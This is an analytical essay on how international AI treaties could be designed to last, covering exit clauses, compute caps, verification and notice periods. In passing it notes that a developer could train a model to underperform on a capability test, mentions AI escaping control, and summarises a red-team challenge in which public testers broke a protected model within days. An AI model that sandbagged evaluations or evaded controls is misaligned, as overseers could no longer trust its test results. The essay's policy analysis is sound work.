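The announcement gives no term, review date or exit rule, which is unsurprising for a proposal at this stage. The compact would depend on the next G20 host to keep it going, because the G20 has no permanent secretariat and its presidency changes every year. Britain's AI Security Institute is drafting standards for discussion and could do some of a secretariat's work, but it answers only to the British government.

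Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. If that agreement then lapsed, Britain might have no statute to keep its rules in place. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

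Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May, and officials planned talks for September, the first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi's state visit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

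In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The published accounts of these understandings mention no term, review or notice period. Either government could end the dialogue by not scheduling another meeting. The Standing Consultative Commission of the ABM Treaty was also a private channel between rivals, but its officials had the treaty's agreed limits to discuss.

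### A draft with no end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a far stricter treaty, and supply its full text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely.

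The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that train a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

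The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computation.

An executive council governs the treaty by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. A technical body tracks chips and monitors training. Its head can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, without ratification by each state. This is faster than the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, but the other member states have no vote. They attend a review conference every three years, which Scher and colleagues suggest may not be often enough.

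The council must approve every challenge inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. To compensate for its weaker inspections, the draft gives both countries all the data the technical body collects and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

A party can leave on 12 months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" formula. During those months it must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still sabotage or attack facilities they believe are being used to develop superintelligence.

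These terms may discourage lawful exit more than they discourage breaking the treaty. In the two-rival model, notice protects restraint only if cheating is worse for a government than leaving openly. Under these terms, a government that gives notice loses its chips, while one that cheats keeps them until it is caught. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are hard to build, and cite North Korea's departure from the NPT. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and licences that stop chips from working unless several parties keep renewing them.

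The threat of attack also has a weak legal basis. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create duties for a state outside it without that state's consent, so a state that had left would not have to tolerate a strike. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers dispute how far that right covers attacks meant to prevent a future danger.

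The treaty would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They doubt that a five-year pause would be enough and want governments to prepare for one lasting decades. But the articles on duration and revision include none of these conditions, so the limits would stay until the United States and China both agreed to relax them.

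The proposed path to the treaty has six stages. The second includes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials, much like the one announced in September 2026. The limits do not come until the fourth.

### Making the limit depend on the model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would require audits for training above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause projects whose risks they judged unacceptable. Such a treaty has less need for an end date, because developers can proceed whenever they pass the audit. Its durability would depend on whether governments let the institutes pause projects.

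Their review of earlier proposals shows widely different thresholds. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve it from 10²⁴ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and others would define the levels by risk instead, and keep their prohibition "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". That phrase does not specify who would decide whether the mechanisms were adequate, or how.

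### Finke's test for relaxing the limits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up this question. A relaxation condition, in his terms, is one that raises the limit once the parties have met it. He assumes a cap on training computation, signed by China and the members of NATO, with no means of shutting down one another's chips. He found no older treaty that specified when its danger would be over. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

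- Accuracy: the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies work to satisfy it for their own reasons.
- Verifiability: all parties can see whether someone has met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty when they are more afraid, so they should care more about it once the fear fades. Conditions that governments find acceptable during a crisis may therefore seem intolerable to their successors.

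His grades for each option are:

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
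| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Leaving the condition for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The table orders the graded options by Finke's criteria, assuming each criterion outweighs all those below it. Finke does not rank the options himself, and the grades are one person's judgement. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

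Preparedness ranks best but is the hardest to define. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. The parties could let an expert council decide when progress was sufficient, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council and resent its power. The parties could instead set a technical test, such as building a capable model that nobody can trick into producing harmful output. Finke cites an experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

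Companies that want to train larger models would also have strong reasons to influence the experts. Industry engineers served on the ozone treaty's technology panel, but producers stood to profit from tighter limits on the old chemicals, whereas AI developers would profit from looser limits on training. Many of the people qualified to judge those limits have worked for AI developers or may want to.

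A record without incidents is easier to check, but it covers only models below the cap, so it is weak evidence about models above it. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A global AI project would need unprecedented cooperation. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing.

If a treaty sets no condition, the general law of treaties applies. Finke thinks a state might then invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider came close to overtaking the signatories. But that rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed this one would find it hard to argue that they had not foreseen it.

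Under a fixed term, developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to expand, so the parties might have to restrict those preparations too. A known date also lets lobbyists time their pressure on governments, as the naval conference of 1935 did for Japanese opponents of naval limits.

### Five years, and then a decision

Finke recommends a fixed term to buy time, despite its low accuracy. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation wrote the conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke models the proposal on the 1985 ozone convention, which put research before limits, but would impose the limits first and leave only the conditions for later. The parties would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree on any, they could extend the limits by two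 years or end them.

Under this design, a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the term to end, much as New START lapsed without anyone having to withdraw. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits instead stay in place when the parties disagree, so one country could prolong them after the danger had passed. The NPT suggests a compromise, since its parties voted in 1995 only on how long to extend it after its first term. An AI treaty could likewise make its parties choose after five years between agreed conditions and another fixed period.

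Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice. His example is an outsider that obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to resume training by the time the outsider was ready. Finke's aim is to protect the state that leaves. Notice periods usually protect the states that stay, and whether four months would be enough for them depends on how quickly they could respond.

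Some of his summaries of older treaties contain errors that affect the comparison. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. His four months is therefore longer than the notice required by the NPT, New START, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. It is still short by general standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

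Finke also says Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty "at the end of the 24-year period", although he correctly puts the minimum term at about 14 years. Japan actually gave notice less than 13 years after signing. The error matters because he cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

### The texts compared

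| Text | Limit on AI capability | Who checks | Review | Duration and exit | How the terms change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | Members report on themselves | Conference with no fixed interval | No end date; about three months' notice | Every party must accept an amendment |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | Nobody | Annual report and meeting | No duties to leave | A new UN resolution |
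| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None so far | Independent experts, not yet named | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| US–China understandings | None | Nobody | Dialogue without a published long-term schedule | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP per training run | Technical body, American and Chinese inspectors | Every three years | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of chips | US–China consensus; 30-day emergency changes |
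| Finke | A cap on computation, size left open | Left to other proposals | Decision after five years | Five years, perhaps two more; four months' notice | Parties relax the cap under agreed conditions |

Only Scher and colleagues make much use of issue linkage. Their draft denies AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol cut outsiders off from trade in CFCs. The Protocol also gave the makers of CFC substitutes a commercial reason to defend its limits, but none of the six gives any industry such a reason. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for chips in monitored facilities. Such payments might reduce opposition at the start, but an owner that has sold its chips gains nothing from defending the treaty later.

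## Which features carry over to AI

The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, which covered most of the three years it took to build a battleship. AI changes faster than warships did, so notice periods and review dates copied from older treaties would give rivals less protection. Other features depended on objects that inspectors could count or on companies that profited from the limits, and AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

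### How much changes during a notice period

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

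At that pace, a horizon becomes 2^(n/3.6) times as long after n months. The table compares this with two other measures of progress. The first is an estimate, used by Scher and colleagues in their draft treaty, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The second is an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024.

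| Interval | Growth in time horizon | Gain from better methods at a fixed computing cap | Points on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (notice, Council of Europe convention) | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.5 |
| 4 months (notice, Finke) | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 4.7 |
| 12 months (notice, Scher and colleagues) | 10 times | 3 times | 14 |
| 3 years (review, Scher and colleagues) | 10 doublings | 27 times | 42 |
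| 5 years (first term, Finke) | Almost 17 doublings | 243 times | 70 |

The horizon figures describe today's race, in which companies keep adding chips. Binding limits would slow that race, so the bottom rows are not forecasts of what would happen under a treaty. The column for a fixed cap comes closer to such a forecast, but could be wrong in either direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some better methods may emerge only at larger scales, so a cap might slow them too. But AI now does part of the research, which could speed up progress in methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have lately advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If methods improved at twice the assumed pace, a fixed cap would allow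 nine times as much after a year instead of three.

One check on the 3.6 months is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is the more useful number for setting a notice period, but some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

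Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that test tasks are tidier than real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that holds, a year's notice spans much less than a tenfold change. Epoch AI's index also suggests slower change, since 14 points is less than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

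The measures of AI progress give different results for notice periods, though all of them show only a modest change over four months. Even on the measure that shows the slowest progress, five years brings almost nine times the change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a review conference held every five years could not keep limits up to date. An AI treaty would need a body that can make decisions between conferences, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

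### Construction times and the gap between rivals

Finke takes his four-month figure from the fastest data-centre project so far. The figure depends on the size of the cap, which he assumes is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. Four months is a cautious choice, because the fastest construction now planned for a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months. He concedes that a lower cap would apply to smaller sites, which companies could build sooner.

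An outsider that already had a data centre with a thousand H100 chips could pass the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP, without any new construction for satellites to spot. The chips would reach the cap in 29 days if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. Many existing data centres hold more than a thousand.

A rival that has to match a departing state needs skill as well as buildings. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI gives seven months as the average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. More recent estimates differ:

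- According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), this Chinese model took 93 days to match a closed American one. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may widen to nine months, partly because of export controls.
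- In cyberattack tests in July, an earlier version, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports.

If China needed seven months to catch up after an American withdrawal, four months' notice would cut the American lead to about three months. The notice would cover a 93-day gap entirely and reduce a 14-month gap to ten months. These estimates hold only if China could use the notice period to catch up. Its treaty duties would continue until that period ended, so it could plan and buy chips but not train above the cap, and export controls might block the chip purchases. The clause would help the United States less if China withdrew, because the United States would already be ahead.

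Today's gap is also a poor guide to the gap several years into a treaty. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability comes from smuggled chips and from distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). Under a shared cap, the leader could not pull far ahead, and the follower would have time to catch up. By the end of Finke's five years, the two sides might differ mainly in how many chips they owned and in their unpublished methods.

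### What inspectors can count

Large training runs need specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings visible in satellite images. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses nuclear arms control to examine whether inspectors could take advantage of this. He compares three groups of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and the test bans. In each group the strongest verification system has no known major failure, while some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. This record would not include any violation that everyone missed.

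Baker proposes mechanisms built into the most advanced chips that would record how their owners use them. Inspectors would catch chips on their way to undeclared sites, find undeclared sites, and check that nobody had tampered with the chips. By his rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost no more than the inspections of nuclear material that states already accept. Owners would worry about revealing secrets, but the location of a data centre is hardly more sensitive than the locations of nuclear bases, which the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed to each other.

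His optimism depends on engineers developing inspection methods that protect private data at an acceptable cost, and on governments setting up a limited system early, with powers they could extend quickly. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors covered research reactors before whole national programmes, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Weak systems do not always grow stronger, however. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, which suggests that a system needs some authority and staff to begin with.

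Small runs are much harder to count. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. On the same assumption about speed, such a cluster would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to threaten the main limit. But it would take only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts requiring approval.

Better methods cannot be counted and are difficult for even a willing host to show to outsiders. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its broad conclusions about risk and state where they relied on secret material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations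 were unsure how to combine it.

Coe and Vaynman's dilemma is close to its worst here. An inspector who understood a laboratory's methods well enough to judge them would also know enough to copy them. If an American company will not publish such evidence at home, the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to show it to each other's inspectors. A neutral body that saw everything and announced only its verdict might get further, but a side that disliked the verdict could not check it.

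Governments can at least test the models that other countries release without asking permission, much as they can monitor each other by satellite. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026, published by NIST, the American standards agency). Such tests would show if a country's public models had suddenly passed the level the treaty allowed, but they cannot cover models that a government keeps secret.

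Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) are firmer about inspection in *Governing dual-use technologies*, calling verification a necessary foundation for any AI agreement. They compare the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. The selection problem weakens their comparison too. AI resembles both the chemical and biological cases, since chips are like chemical stockpiles and methods are like biological know-how.

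### Whether a computing cap can keep its meaning

In Lippert's comparison, numerical limits between rival great powers usually failed when no outside body oversaw them. A cap on training runs would differ somewhat from those limits because it restricts the size of each run rather than a country's total, so the parties need no agreed ratio of the sort that Japan rejected in 1936. A closer precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. However, seismometers can estimate the size of an explosion from another continent, and nothing comparable measures a training run from outside. An equal cap would also let the country with more chips run more models at once.

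Like the CFE Treaty's ceilings, though, the cap limits quantity but not quality. To hold capability steady while methods improve at the pace Scher and colleagues assume, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would fall below 10²² after a little over four years and to about 4 × 10²¹ after five. By then, 16 unmonitored chips could complete a forbidden run in about a week.

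An adjustment procedure could therefore keep the cap meaningful for about four years, after which inspectors would have to look for very small clusters. The draft's ban on research into more efficient training is meant to lengthen this period. If the ban doubled the time each improvement took, the four years would become eight. But the treaty's lifespan would then depend on the research ban, which is the provision inspectors can verify least.

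How the parties decide matters as much as how often they do. Tightening a limit under the ozone treaty takes up to a year, and an AI cap would loosen threefold in that time. Requiring consensus could take even longer. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to impede updates to the lists of controlled goods, which led other members to impose controls outside the arrangement. It might help to write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the cap each year unless the parties agree to stop it. A single government could then no longer weaken the cap by blocking a decision. But it could block an agreement to stop cuts that had become unnecessary, so the schedule would need an end date or a condition for relaxing it.

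Another option is to limit what models can do. Finke mentions limits on systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without help, and Baker gives the example of stopping a training run once the model reaches a set score on a test of offensive cyber skills. Better training methods would not weaken such a limit. However, a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and Finke acknowledges that nobody has yet specified capability levels that resist that kind of manipulation. A computing cap can also prevent a dangerous model from being built, whereas a test can only be run on a model that already exists.

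### Benefits that a treaty could withhold

Older treaty bodies reward their members. The IAEA helps members use nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise share safe AI applications with its members. Access to chips, cloud computing and markets, which a few countries control, would be a larger reward.

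Chips are an awkward reward for joining because a state also needs them to break the treaty. A country that joins, receives a hundred thousand chips and then leaves is better placed to race than before. A refrigerator factory gave its owner no such advantage. Cloud access avoids this problem because the provider keeps the hardware, can watch for large training runs and can cut off a customer within hours. But a government is unlikely to put its military work on a rival's cloud, so the threat of losing access would mainly affect companies.

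Smuggling and distillation weaken linkage further, because outsiders who can already obtain part of what members receive lose less by staying out. The threat of exclusion also encourages a large country to make its own chips, and the threat stops working once it can. Control over chips would probably weaken with time, whereas the ozone treaty's trade bans became more powerful as membership grew.

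A benefit can also disappear because the country providing it changes its mind. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then reduced its compliance as the pressure grew. An AI treaty whose main reward was American chips would have the same weakness, since Washington could end the bargain by changing its export rules. Rewards from several suppliers would be harder to withdraw all at once.

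### Who would defend the limits

The ozone treaty lasted partly because chemical companies sold substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. AI has no obvious equivalent, but several groups might earn a living from supervision. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law Illinois passed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will then have staff and clients because of the law, so they will have a reason to oppose its repeal.

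Auditors earn money when developers build models and have to show that they are safe, so a treaty that allows training after an audit, like the one Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose, would suit auditors. A flat ban would leave them with little to audit. The people who check AI also depend on those they check. METR needs companies to give it access, and Anthropic could decide what the public saw. Government institutes are more independent of companies but less independent of their own governments. The US government absorbed its arms control agency in 1999, which shows how easily such a body can disappear.

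Insurers might do more. They helped enforce the tanker equipment rule, and they could likewise refuse to cover a data centre without a certificate. That would put pressure on private owners every year, whether or not voters were worried. But a government can do without commercial insurance, so a secret state project would escape this pressure.

AI developers are the most likely opponents of limits, though some may support them. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. American CFC producers also came to accept international limits, but they could expect to profit from selling substitutes. A company that has spent heavily on chips for larger models would lose money under a cap, and might withdraw its support after a year of poor earnings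 or a change of chief executive.

Companies that sell services based on existing models would lose less from a cap on training. Finke expects a treaty to leave the use of today's models largely unrestricted, so a cap would even protect these companies from a better-funded rival with a larger model. That gives them a commercial reason to keep the cap, which makes them the closest AI equivalent to the companies that made CFC substitutes. Nobody has tested whether they would act on that reason, and they buy their models from the developers that a cap would hurt.

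Armed services present a harder problem because they may want more capable models to find targets or break into networks. The treaty would also have to either give inspectors access to classified computing sites or exempt those sites, as the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence. Presidents have usually won military support for arms treaties by offering other weapons. With AI, the obvious offer would be more computing power for military use of existing models, but this would also increase the number of chips that could be used to break the treaty.

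### A lead that nobody can match

In the two-rival model, restraint fails however patient the rivals are if one can never catch up and the lead is worth more than holding back. Whether AI offers such a lead depends on how much it can speed up its own development. Suppose one country is seven months ahead and its models double the speed of its research, while the other's research continues at the old pace. After a year, the gap is 19 months. The rival's response time keeps growing for as long as the difference in speed lasts.

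Davidson describes this feedback as a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better models. He takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. He calls an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of this process, far from inevitable. Naam's figures imply even slower progress. Governments would have to negotiate without knowing whether Davidson or Naam is right, and a government that thinks a permanent lead is even fairly likely has a strong reason to seize it first.

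Mutual restraint is easier when rivals can respond quickly to a breach. A treaty between the United States and China is therefore easier to sustain when the American lead is small and a breach brings little advantage. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to curb distillation so that American companies can slow down on their own without China catching up, which requires a large and lasting lead. Measures that protect such a lead help if no treaty is possible, but they would make a treaty harder to keep.

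If the other parties have no hope of matching a breach, they can still try to stop it before it succeeds. A cap far below the dangerous level gives them more time, because a cheating party needs longer to reach that level. If getting there takes 12 months and inspectors notice after two, the others have ten months to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force. Notice periods and review conferences do almost nothing to help stop a breach, and a domestic constituency helps only if it reports the breach. As AI methods improve, a cheating party needs less time each year to reach the dangerous level, but governments still need just as long to agree on a response.
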